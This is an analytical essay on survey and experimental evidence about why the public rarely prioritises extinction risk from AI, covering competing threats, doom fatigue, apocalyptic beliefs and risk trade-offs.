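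Polls from the November 2026 midterm elections showed how much the form of the question matters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found AI at the bottom of the list of what drove people's votes, with 1 per cent. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes an exit poll that asked about data centres separately, in which 23 per cent of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. An issue can therefore matter to half the electorate even if almost nobody ranks it first. The voters who cited data centres weren't necessarily thinking about extinction, since people oppose them for reasons such as energy prices and lost jobs.

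### How likely extinction would have to be

Perhaps people think extinction is too unlikely to be a top priority. Matthew Coleman and three colleagues examined this in five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked participants about extinction from all causes together.

The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become the very highest priority of governments and society. In China the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. For 71 per cent of the American and 64 per cent of the Chinese participants, this threshold was higher than the chance they expected.

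Such a high threshold could keep people from prioritising any threat if they apply it to each one separately. Someone who gives nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI an independent 10 per cent chance each puts the total risk at 34 per cent. That total passes the 30 per cent threshold, but each threat, including AI, falls far short of it. Nobody has tested whether people reason like this. Coleman and colleagues recommend comparing questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause.

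In another of the studies, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritise them. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than random rankings would have, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

This list covered extinction from all causes in a single item, so other extinction threats can't have lowered that item's rank. People who rank extinction from any cause below homelessness would presumably rank extinction from AI below homelessness too.

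People sounded much more alarmed when the question didn't mention other issues. Of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world was spending 2 per cent of its income on this and wanted it to spend 11 per cent. But 71 per cent of the same people gave percentages implying that extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority, so at least a third of the 185 must have contradicted themselves.

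Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. The researchers hoped this would make participants notice how much worse extinction is. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. They practised on examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands.

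Everyone then compared preventing extinction with five other issues, including healthcare and education. A score of +3 meant they strongly favoured preventing extinction, and −3 meant they strongly favoured the other issue.

| Measure | City question: control | City question: treated | Training: control | Training: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance required for top priority (%) | 20 | 9.5 | 22 | 20 |
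| People who required more than they expected (%) | 75 | 63 | 61 | 77 |
| Average priority score | +0.54 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question halved the chance of extinction people required before they would put it first, but barely changed their priorities. The training changed neither. People who took it estimated a lower chance of extinction, with a median of 5 per cent instead of 12, so more of them thought extinction too unlikely to come first, when the researchers had expected fewer to think so.

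Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But their two control groups, surveyed only two months apart, differed by 1.2 points on the same scale, with one leaning towards preventing extinction and the other leaning away from it. The earlier questions were worded differently, which may have been enough to move people from one side to the other. Perhaps incidental changes in wording can easily shift people's priorities, even though arguments rarely do.

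### What people say when they reject the CAIS statement

The closest evidence we have of people discounting the threat from AI in their own words comes from Americans who disagreed with the CAIS statement. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults about the statement and estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey in which 1,101 people explained their answers. Two researchers categorized the reasons in the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the statement. A comment could contain more than one reason.

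| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22 |
| People will control AI | 9 |
| AI brings benefits | 9 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3 |

Of these reasons, only "other priorities" could reflect people discounting the threat from AI because of other threats, since disbelief and "not yet" do not depend on other threats. "Other priorities" overlaps with "not yet", however. Eight per cent of those who disagreed gave both reasons, often by saying that another danger was more imminent.

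Some of the comments about other priorities name the other threats. One person wrote that environmental change will "make us extinct way way sooner than AI", a belief that gives them a reason to value preventing an AI catastrophe less. Another commenter wanted resources for AI to go to climate change and social movements instead. Many people brought up climate change, which the CAIS statement doesn't mention, so they must have thought of it themselves.

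In most of the published comments, however, people just say that AI is less serious than something else ("It's not nuclear war bad"). This ranks the two dangers but doesn't show that fear of one reduces fear of the other. The statement also encourages the comparison by putting AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities notes that some people may have objected only to the word "alongside" and would still support action on AI.

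The 36 per cent is also a share of a minority, and comes to about 123 people, or one in nine of everyone surveyed. Many of them probably weren't discounting AI in any sense that matters here. But people often don't know why they hold an opinion, so some who gave a different reason may have been influenced by other threats without realising it.

Among people below the median age of 30, 43 per cent mentioned other priorities, compared with 28 per cent of older people. Rethink Priorities suggests that the difference arose because many of the comments were about climate change and other progressive causes, and adds that a larger study should check the result.

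Young people's answers to other polls fit this explanation. In the June 2023 poll, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement, though most still agreed. Two months earlier, YouGov had found that under-30s were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Young Americans thus seem to have been more afraid of extinction from AI than older Americans but less willing to call it a global priority, as one would expect if they put climate change ahead of AI. However, the two polls asked different people.

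### Opinions that are still forming

Some of the people who tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity may not believe it. In April 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction from AI was, an estimated 66 per cent of Americans chose "not at all likely". In June it asked for the percentage chance by 2100 instead. The average answer was 26 per cent and the median was 15, and only 13 per cent of people would have answered exactly zero. Opinion is unlikely to have changed so much in two months. Many people probably had no number in mind until the pollster asked for one, and may not have had a clear opinion either.

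A voter with only a vague feeling that AI could go badly might choose "likely" in The Argument's poll and then never think about it again. She would have little reason to put AI ahead of paying her rent. In a discussion of the poll, the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said that public opinion on AI is still forming and that nothing about it is stable.

Support for action is also less common than fear of AI. In the September 2026 Politico poll described by The Blaze, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development. At least 15 per cent therefore saw such a risk and did not favour a pause.

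But weak beliefs can't be the whole explanation. Warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news that September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by the end of the month 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Six weeks later, the Republican pollster still found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove votes. If vagueness were the main obstacle, such prominent warnings should have led at least a few per cent of voters to vote on AI.

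### Far away and out of people's hands

About a fifth of those who rejected the CAIS statement said AI was not a threat yet. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated AI's current inability to cause extinction as enough reason not to worry about it now. That reason is enough only if the danger will be slow to arrive, or if governments can deal with it quickly when it does.

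Jain and his colleagues also think the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. This fits their explanation, though it concerns jobs rather than extinction.

The best evidence that people respond more to nearby harms comes from a test of campaign messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

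Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, followed by inequality and mental health, which people tended to reject. Extinction came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth. All the messages were about AI, so extinction did not lose votes to climate change or nuclear war.

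The test measures only how messages compare with each other. A message about extinction might persuade many people to sign a petition and still rank below one about children. Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say about extinction, and a single bad one can lower the score of a whole theme, as an odd message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction is a weak message, but their test does not distinguish between them. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about things unlike anything they have experienced. The first explanation seems the least convincing, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet did better. The researchers mention *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that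 affected both public opinion and policy. They think it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If so, the threat from AI is hard to care about because nobody has lived through anything like it.

People may also leave AI off their list of priorities because they feel they can't do anything about it. In the webinar Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the 2026 midterms, said voters felt that the world was spinning faster and was less and less in their control. He said they weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. Blue Rose Research found that 57 per cent of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up.

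Few people think extinction is beyond anyone's control. In one of Coleman's studies, 92 per cent of participants said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in another study rated who could make a meaningful difference on a scale from 1 to 7, giving governments an average of 5.8, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Feeling powerless might therefore stop someone from joining a campaign, but it is a weaker explanation of why they don't care how their government handles AI, because they think the government could help. Perhaps they see no candidate who would make it do so.

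### Predictions of doom that failed

People may also take AI less seriously because they have heard so many predictions of doom. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor traces these predictions to the First World War, after which many thinkers expected the next great war to destroy civilisation. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said air power would wipe out European civilisation. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs, designed to leave radiation that would stay lethal for years. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich warned of mass starvation in the 1970s.

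Landau-Taylor thinks predictions of apocalypse follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe a danger that would be fatal in its most extreme form, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then argue on weaker grounds that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists spread the story without the caveats. When the apocalypse hasn't happened after 20 or 30 years, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks people who predict an AI catastrophe make the same jump from "possible" to "soon", and that others should demand a complete argument before believing them.

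It is reasonable to ask whether false alarms about one threat should make people doubt another. But the claim that they do have this effect on the public rests on history, with no data to test it. One person who rejected the CAIS statement did recall writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". But Rethink Priorities did not find failed predictions given as a reason often enough to count them.

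Fear of nuclear war is a bigger problem for the theory. People have expected a nuclear apocalypse since 1945, so on Landau-Taylor's account they should have lost interest decades ago, but nuclear war still comes first in most polls on extinction threats. YouGov found that older people, who have waited longest, were as worried about nuclear weapons as the young. Even if events such as the invasion of Ukraine revived the fear, decades of false alarms did not stop people from taking the threat seriously again.

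Whether failed predictions *should* make people doubt warnings about AI is a separate question. *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened. Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers is some evidence about the chance of one, but very little evidence about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Landau-Taylor accepts that the failed predictions may have little bearing on the abstract case for doom, and that each prediction deserves to be judged on its technical merits.

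Failed predictions can still be a reason to have less trust in the people who make them. Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that warnings of this kind come true 10 per cent of the time or 1 per cent of the time. He should give a new warning a 5.5 per cent chance of coming true. If he then learns that five earlier warnings all failed, he should consider the 1 per cent rate more likely, which lowers his estimate for the new warning by only a fifth, to about 4.4 per cent. Five failures are weak evidence because they would happen 59 per cent of the time even if every warning had a 10 per cent chance of coming true.

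Even a fifth may be too much for predictions of human extinction. If one had come true, nobody would be left to know it, so living people can only have seen such predictions fail, however dangerous the past was. Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine still counts against him, because a famine would have left plenty of survivors to confirm it.

The argument also has supporters among people who take AI risk seriously. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay for readers of the online forum Less Wrong, recalls that the writer's parents responded "This again" to each new doom, from overpopulation to the end of the Mayan calendar. The writer thinks there is a real concern about AI, but proposes that the community reconsider its focus on doom if life in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. The first person to reply objects that most people with short timelines expect the critical period later, perhaps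 between 2032 and 2037, so being alive and well in 2028 would prove little.

This kind of doubt comes from catastrophes that people have usually stopped expecting, so it isn't discounting because of other threats.

### What people put ahead of AI

Other extinction threats are mostly not near the top of U.S. voters' lists of concerns, so they probably aren't what is crowding out AI. About four in ten voters in the 2026 midterms thought the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves fewer than a third of voters for all other issues.

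Climate change did even worse in a Gallup poll of 1,057 registered voters that October. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that it came last of 11 issues, with 29 per cent calling it extremely important to their vote. The figure was 50 per cent for both the economy and healthcare, and 47 per cent for the war in Iran. Some voters may have feared that the war would turn nuclear, but people have many other reasons to care about a war, such as its effect on petrol prices.

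Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans were very concerned about petrol and energy prices in early October, up from 43 per cent in January, before the conflict with Iran. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Someone who is very concerned about both but can name only two issues will probably name the cost of living first.

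Other extinction threats rank higher than AI in some surveys. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025, about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland considered AI less important than war and climate change. But they also considered it less important than unemployment and mental health, so AI would still have been well down the list without those two extinction threats.

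Other extinction threats therefore probably explain little of the gap in The Argument's poll. If nuclear weapons disappeared and the climate stopped warming, most voters who expect AI to end humanity would still put prices, healthcare and democracy ahead of it. The main exception is a minority, often young, who compare AI with other global dangers and think climate change should come first. They do seem to give AI a lower priority because of climate change, but few of their comments suggest that it makes them think extinction from AI is less likely or less worth preventing.

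## Does expecting the end of the world make people give up or act?

Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime tend to see global threats as more severe than other people do, and to support more drastic action against them. But those who think God will bring about the end are less willing to support such action. People who fear nuclear war also seem to save less money. Expecting disaster soon seems to make people give up only if they also believe nobody can, or should, change the outcome.

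People who expect one catastrophe to kill them have a reason to discount the value of preventing others. Most research tests only whether people who expect the end of the world support prevention less. It rarely separates the threat they expect from the threat they are asked to prevent.

### A survey of people who expect the end

The most direct evidence comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. Earlier researchers mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a questionnaire covering five beliefs: how soon the world will end, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

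The main survey, in mid-2025, covered 1,409 American Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9 per cent of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

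In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, some to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia, and some to mean the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet. A Christian who expects Jesus to return and restore the Earth may agree that the world is about to end without expecting humanity to die out.

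Muslims scored highest on average on all five beliefs. Among Christians, evangelicals scored highest on believing that the end is near, that it will have a divine cause and that its outcome will be good. People with no religion were the least likely to expect the end soon, but about as likely as everyone else to think humans could cause it. Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

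Each participant then answered questions about one kind of global risk, assigned at random from five: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (such as natural disasters), geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal (such as a pandemic) or technological (such as AI or disinformation). About 280 people considered each kind, rating how severe the risk was and how far they would tolerate its harms. They also said whether they would support three extreme responses: spending 10 per cent of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

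The table shows how the five beliefs were related to these answers.

| Belief about the end of the world | What it went with |
|---|---|
| It is near | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some influence over it | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |
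| It will turn out to be good | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |

The first row matters most for discounting. If people who expect the world to end soon thought prevention was pointless, they should have been less willing than others to spend a tenth of GDP on it. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, a press release about the study, Billet says these people "care deeply" about the future.

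However, some participants must have been answering about the threat they expected to end the world. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone will naturally rate technological risks as severe if assigned that category. A test for discounting would look at people who expect nuclear war to kill everyone but have to answer about technology. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these two groups, because both think humans will cause the end.

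Random assignment limits how much this could matter. Suppose each believer fears one of the five kinds of risk and rates it 2 points higher than other people do. Only a fifth of believers will have been asked about the kind they fear. If the other four-fifths rated their assigned risk half a point lower than other people did, because they expected something else to end the world first, the two effects would cancel out. Believers in a near end gave higher ratings overall, so in this simplified case they must have lowered their ratings of other risks by less than a quarter of the amount they added for the one they feared.

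Believers may also be gloomier in general. That would raise all their ratings and could hide some discounting.

### How strong the link is

End-of-world beliefs explained about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). This is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes, equivalent to a single trait having a correlation of about 0.4 with the answers.

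Political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. StudyFinds contrasts this with the figures above, but the 6 per cent doesn't measure how well conservatism predicts people's views of risk, so the contrast can't show whether conservatism or end-of-world beliefs predict those views better. A better reason to take the beliefs seriously is that they still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for political orientation, personal experience of the risk and community norms.

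The study is correlational because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of risk but not the beliefs. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the results held after controlling for neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which rules out some obvious alternative explanations. The controls don't rule out the reverse explanation, that people already alarmed about climate change conclude from it that the world is ending.

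Support for action was also easy to express, since each person considered only one kind of risk and didn't have to choose between several. Thinking about a different risk may change which policies people support. *Credible Threat* compares two surveys of 400 people each, one about the coronavirus pandemic and one about climate change. Both asked about three policies for climate research. On average, people in the climate survey supported 1.0 of the three, and people in the pandemic survey supported 0.6. For pandemic research, the averages were 1.5 in the climate survey and 1.7 in the pandemic survey. There was no survey on a neutral subject, so it is unclear whether thinking about the pandemic lowered support for climate research or thinking about the climate raised it.

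### Welcoming the end and trying to prevent it

Billet and his colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk, as one would expect, but were also more willing to support extreme action against global threats. The researchers could not explain why these people would support such action rather than sit back and wait.

People can tolerate a danger and still want to reduce it, as firefighters do. In the DW interview, Billet suggested that people who believe their own actions matter in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. This would explain their tolerance, and perhaps why believers who have a part to play take action. It is less clear why someone who merely looks forward to the end would want to spend a tenth of GDP on delaying it.

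The choice of extreme actions may be part of the explanation. Martial law would suspend the political order and a revolution would end it, which is close to what some people mean by the end of the world. A person who thinks society is rotten and that something better will replace it might support both actions even if neither reduced the risk of a pandemic. The controls for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, but neither measures a wish for the political order to fall. Comparing support for the spending with support for the revolution would test the explanation better.

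People who expect to survive the end in some form may also find it easier to accept. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five experiments on belief in an immortal soul. In the first two, firm believers showed less resistance than other participants to an article predicting the end of humanity. In the other three, however, thinking about symbolic immortality made believers in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence for such a prediction. These experiments concern only accepting that humanity will end, which is different from refusing to prevent it.

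### The Second Coming and climate policy

Political scientists had earlier found evidence that expecting the end does make people give up. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, argue that people with shorter time horizons resist policies that cost money now and bring benefits later. They found that believers in Christian end-times theology, who expect Jesus to return, were less likely than other Americans to support policies against global warming. By the same reasoning, a high background risk, such as that of nuclear war, reduces the value of preventing other threats.

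HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports a national survey from the mid-2000s in which 56 per cent of Americans said they believed in the Second Coming. This belief reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on global warming by more than 12 per cent, and raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10 per cent. Barker and Bearce controlled for ideology, belief in the authority of the Bible, demographics and climate scepticism.

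The survey Barker and Bearce used asked only whether Jesus will return "someday", so the believers it counted could include people who expect this in 500 years and have no reason to neglect the climate of 2080. When Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022, 55 per cent said Jesus will return, but only 10 per cent thought this would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime. If the proportions were similar among Barker and Bearce's respondents, fewer than one in five believers expected the return soon enough for it to explain their opposition to climate action in the way supposed.

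The question about global warming has problems too. Respondents had to say how far they agreed that it "requires immediate government action" to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life. *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a Religion Dispatches article whose writer spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians, points out that a person could reject this statement for several reasons. Many interviewees distrusted the government, which they felt had taken prayer out of schools. People in all nine focus groups also thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and rejected the idea because they believed the Bible, not science, foretells how the world will end. Someone with that view might reject the survey statement because of the word "catastrophic" and still want cleaner power stations.

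Djupe and Burge (2022), in *Divine attribution?*, had a better measure of how soon people expect the end. They used a telephone survey of 1,018 American adults from late 2012, which asked whether the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation would happen in the respondent's lifetime. Thirteen per cent said it would. On its own, this belief predicted opposition to government action on climate change. But the effect dropped away once Djupe and Burge accounted for other religious beliefs, above all whether people thought that God controls everything, punishes nations for their decisions and sends natural disasters as signs.

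Beliefs about the climate mattered more than any religious factor. When Djupe and Burge added these beliefs to the analysis, being an evangelical was the only religious factor that still had a significant effect, and it shifted the probability of an answer by about 5 percentage points on average. Believing that humans cause climate change shifted it by 15 points, and believing that the weather has become more extreme shifted it by 17.

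One small effect of expecting the end remained. Among people who thought the weather was getting more extreme, those who expected the end in their lifetime were slightly less likely to want the government to do more. They may have taken the weather as a sign that prophecy was being fulfilled. The whole sample included only about 130 end-times believers, so Djupe and Burge could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the very small one they found is weak evidence.

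Other research leaves the question open. Pew Research Center found that people who believe humanity is living in the end times are somewhat less likely to consider climate change a serious problem, but other beliefs that go with this one could explain the difference. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence on such beliefs and climate attitudes mixed, and cites a study in which young evangelical students saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

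Billet's survey and Barker and Bearce's may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Many people who believe in the Second Coming think God will cause the end, and in Billet's survey that belief also went with less support for action. Barker and Bearce attributed believers' opposition to the belief that the end is near, but in Billet's survey that belief went with more support for action.

### Fatalism about the climate

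Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever people do. The Religion Dispatches writer found a clear case of it in a small-town Pentecostal church, where the pastor had just preached about signs of the last days. A congregant, called Julie in the article, said she didn't want polar bears to die, but called their deaths "a part of the world coming to an end like it's supposed to". She thought money spent on research was wasted because it wouldn't help.

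Most people in the focus groups rejected the idea that the end times justify doing nothing, and pointed out that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college. One woman said that the Bible "didn't tell us to be stupid". Some of this may have been talk, since the writer saw little environmental effort beyond recycling. But the people who were resigned were mostly those who felt they were already living in the last days.

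Secular people can be fatalistic too. In a survey about climate change by Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021), over half of young people in ten countries agreed that humanity is doomed. Taken literally, that is fatalism, because it means nothing can save us. But people also say "we're doomed" when they are frightened or angry, and someone who agrees with the statement may still join a climate march. To find out whether respondents have given up, pollsters would have to ask them what could still be done and whether they would help to do it.

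Billet says in the UC Irvine press release that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That claim isn't a result of his survey, in which people who expected the world to end soon tended to support action more, and younger people tended to hold stronger end-of-world beliefs. The claim and the survey results could both be true if dread makes young people want governments to do more but leaves them feeling that their own efforts are useless.

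Frightening messages can also produce disbelief, which is easy to mistake for fatalism. The Religion Dispatches article cites work by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who found that dire messages about global warming reduced people's belief in it and made them less likely to say they would act. People who respond this way have decided the threat is not so bad, whereas a fatalist thinks it is very bad and can't be stopped.

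People who are fatalistic about one threat need not be fatalistic about the rest. Someone might be sure that the climate is beyond saving but still think a treaty could stop dangerous AI. Neither the focus groups nor the surveys included questions about whether people who were fatalistic about one threat felt the same about another.

### Staying at home and saving money

People can support a policy in a survey without acting on it, so it matters whether those who expect the end of the world behave differently. In *Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults*, Resnicow, Bacon and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,074 people in May 2020. They asked whether COVID-19 was a sign that the apocalypse, the return of Jesus or the rapture (when believers are to rise to heaven) was coming. Averaged across the three statements, about one in ten people agreed.

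People who believed this more strongly reported slightly less mask-wearing, distancing and other protective behaviour (r = −0.09), but the association was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for conspiracy beliefs, resentment of being told what to do, politics, religiosity and demographic factors. They also reported more trips from home (r = 0.27), and this association remained significant after the adjustment. But the trips included going to work, seeking health care and helping vulnerable people, so those who made many trips had not necessarily stopped caring about the virus. Resnicow and colleagues had expected believers to take fewer precautions partly because they would welcome the end, but the survey didn't ask whether they welcomed it.

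Saving is a better test of whether people act on their expectations, since money put away for retirement is wasted if nobody lives to retire. Suppose a woman of 35 is deciding whether to save £1,000 until she is 65. If she believes there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a nuclear war will kill her, she should expect a 74 per cent chance of avoiding that fate until she is 65. At 3 per cent a year, this falls to 40 per cent, which gives her much more reason to spend the money now.

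The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect in the United States after the Second World War. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found that the threat of nuclear war had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving, but he did not regard the tests as conclusive. He added measures of how threatened the public felt to a standard equation for predicting saving, a method he explains in the published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). National figures like these can mislead because many other things changed over the same decades.

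*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. It reports that, holding other influences constant, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower when the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 per cent higher.

A 4.1-point fall in the national saving rate seems too large to be purely an effect of fear. Suppose an extra tenth of the population comes to expect a war, and only these people change their behaviour. If they have average incomes, each would have to cut saving by 41 per cent of income to produce that fall, and few people save that much. Either the fear had also spread, in a milder form, to people who didn't call war likely, or the fearful countries also saved less for other reasons.

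Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* compares individual Americans, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, when the Cold War was ending. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less, relative to what they were already saving. The link remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, but unmeasured pessimism could still make people both fear war and doubt that saving is worthwhile.

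These are the best signs that people who expect a catastrophe act as though they have less of a future. They fit the theory that a greater chance of extinction makes people less patient, though a war can shorten a person's expected life without ending humanity. They don't show that frightened people have given up on preventing war. Someone who stops paying into a pension may spend the money on restaurants or give it to a disarmament campaign, and would count as a non-saver either way.

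Fear of AI would be harder to study through people's savings. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone has a reason to stop saving, but so does someone who thinks it will make everyone rich. An economist would have to ask people which they expected before drawing any conclusion from how much they save.

### Who causes the end, and who could stop it

In Billet's survey, people who believed that humans will cause a catastrophe tended to support action more, while people who believed that God will cause it tended to support action less. This is probably because it's easier to believe that humans could prevent a catastrophe if they could stop doing whatever causes it, whereas trying to prevent one caused by God can seem futile or even wrong.

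But someone can blame humans for a threat and still believe that no one can stop it. A woman may think that AI companies will build something that kills everyone and that competition between them makes this unstoppable. She blames humans as firmly as any campaigner does, but she is as resigned as Julie. A poll on how likely AI is to end humanity would group her with a campaigner who gives the same probability and spends every weekend lobbying for a treaty.

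Some measures, by design, fail to separate expecting disaster from thinking that nothing can be done about it. A researcher at the University of Michigan developed an "apocalyptic mindset" scale that combines how dark people think America's future will be with how possible they think it will be to overcome its problems. Someone who expects terrible problems that hard work could solve would get a middling score, as would someone who expects mild problems that nobody can fix, even though only the first person has much reason to act.

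Billet's questionnaire measures how much influence people feel they personally have, and those who felt they had some were more willing to accept drastic government measures. But a person can feel powerless and still think a government could help. Coleman and colleagues found that few people thought humanity could do nothing about extinction, so complete fatalism is probably rare.

Beliefs about control may also affect how a second threat changes a person's view of the first. Someone who thinks nuclear war, climate change and AI are three separate human mistakes might worry that there isn't time to correct them all, and so give one of them a lower priority. Someone who thinks they are all signs of the same prophecy doesn't have to choose which to prioritize, because each new threat seems to confirm the others and none seems worth preventing.

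Some Americans attribute natural disasters to both climate change and the biblical end times. In a survey that Djupe and Burge cite, 62 per cent of Americans attributed recent disasters to climate change and 49 per cent to the end times, so at least 11 per cent must have attributed them to both. In Djupe and Burge's own data, people who expected the end in their lifetime were no less likely than others to think that humans cause climate change. Among people who thought humans cause it, evangelicals were as willing as others to have the government do more about it.

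## Does fear of other catastrophes make people accept a risky technology?

People who fear climate change sometimes accept a risky technology that might limit it, such as nuclear power, but usually reluctantly. No published experiment seems to have tested whether fear of climate change, nuclear war or pandemics makes people more willing to accept a risk of extinction from AI, and polls provide little evidence that it does. Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop. Half of Australians would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for an end to climate change and twenty more years of life.

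A risk-risk trade-off is a choice in which reducing one danger means accepting another. Someone who expects several catastrophes might defend building dangerous AI by arguing that humanity is probably doomed anyway, so there is less to lose, or that AI would rescue humanity from the other threats. Only the rescue argument gives a reason to build it.

### Doomed anyway, or rescued?

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 30 per cent this century, so humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. A new technology with its own independent 10 per cent risk lowers that chance to 63 per cent, a loss of 7 points. The loss would be 10 points if there were no background risk, and only 1 point if the background risk were 90 per cent. A higher background risk therefore gives people less reason to object to the technology, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to want it, even if they are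 certain of extinction.

Expecting humanity to die out anyway therefore justifies accepting a risky technology only if the technology offers some other benefit. Suppose a technology would bring a cure for cancer next year but has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. For someone who thinks humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the century, the technology lowers that chance by one percentage point, which might be a reasonable exchange for the cure. Someone who thinks survival is almost certain would be giving up nearly ten points and might reasonably refuse.

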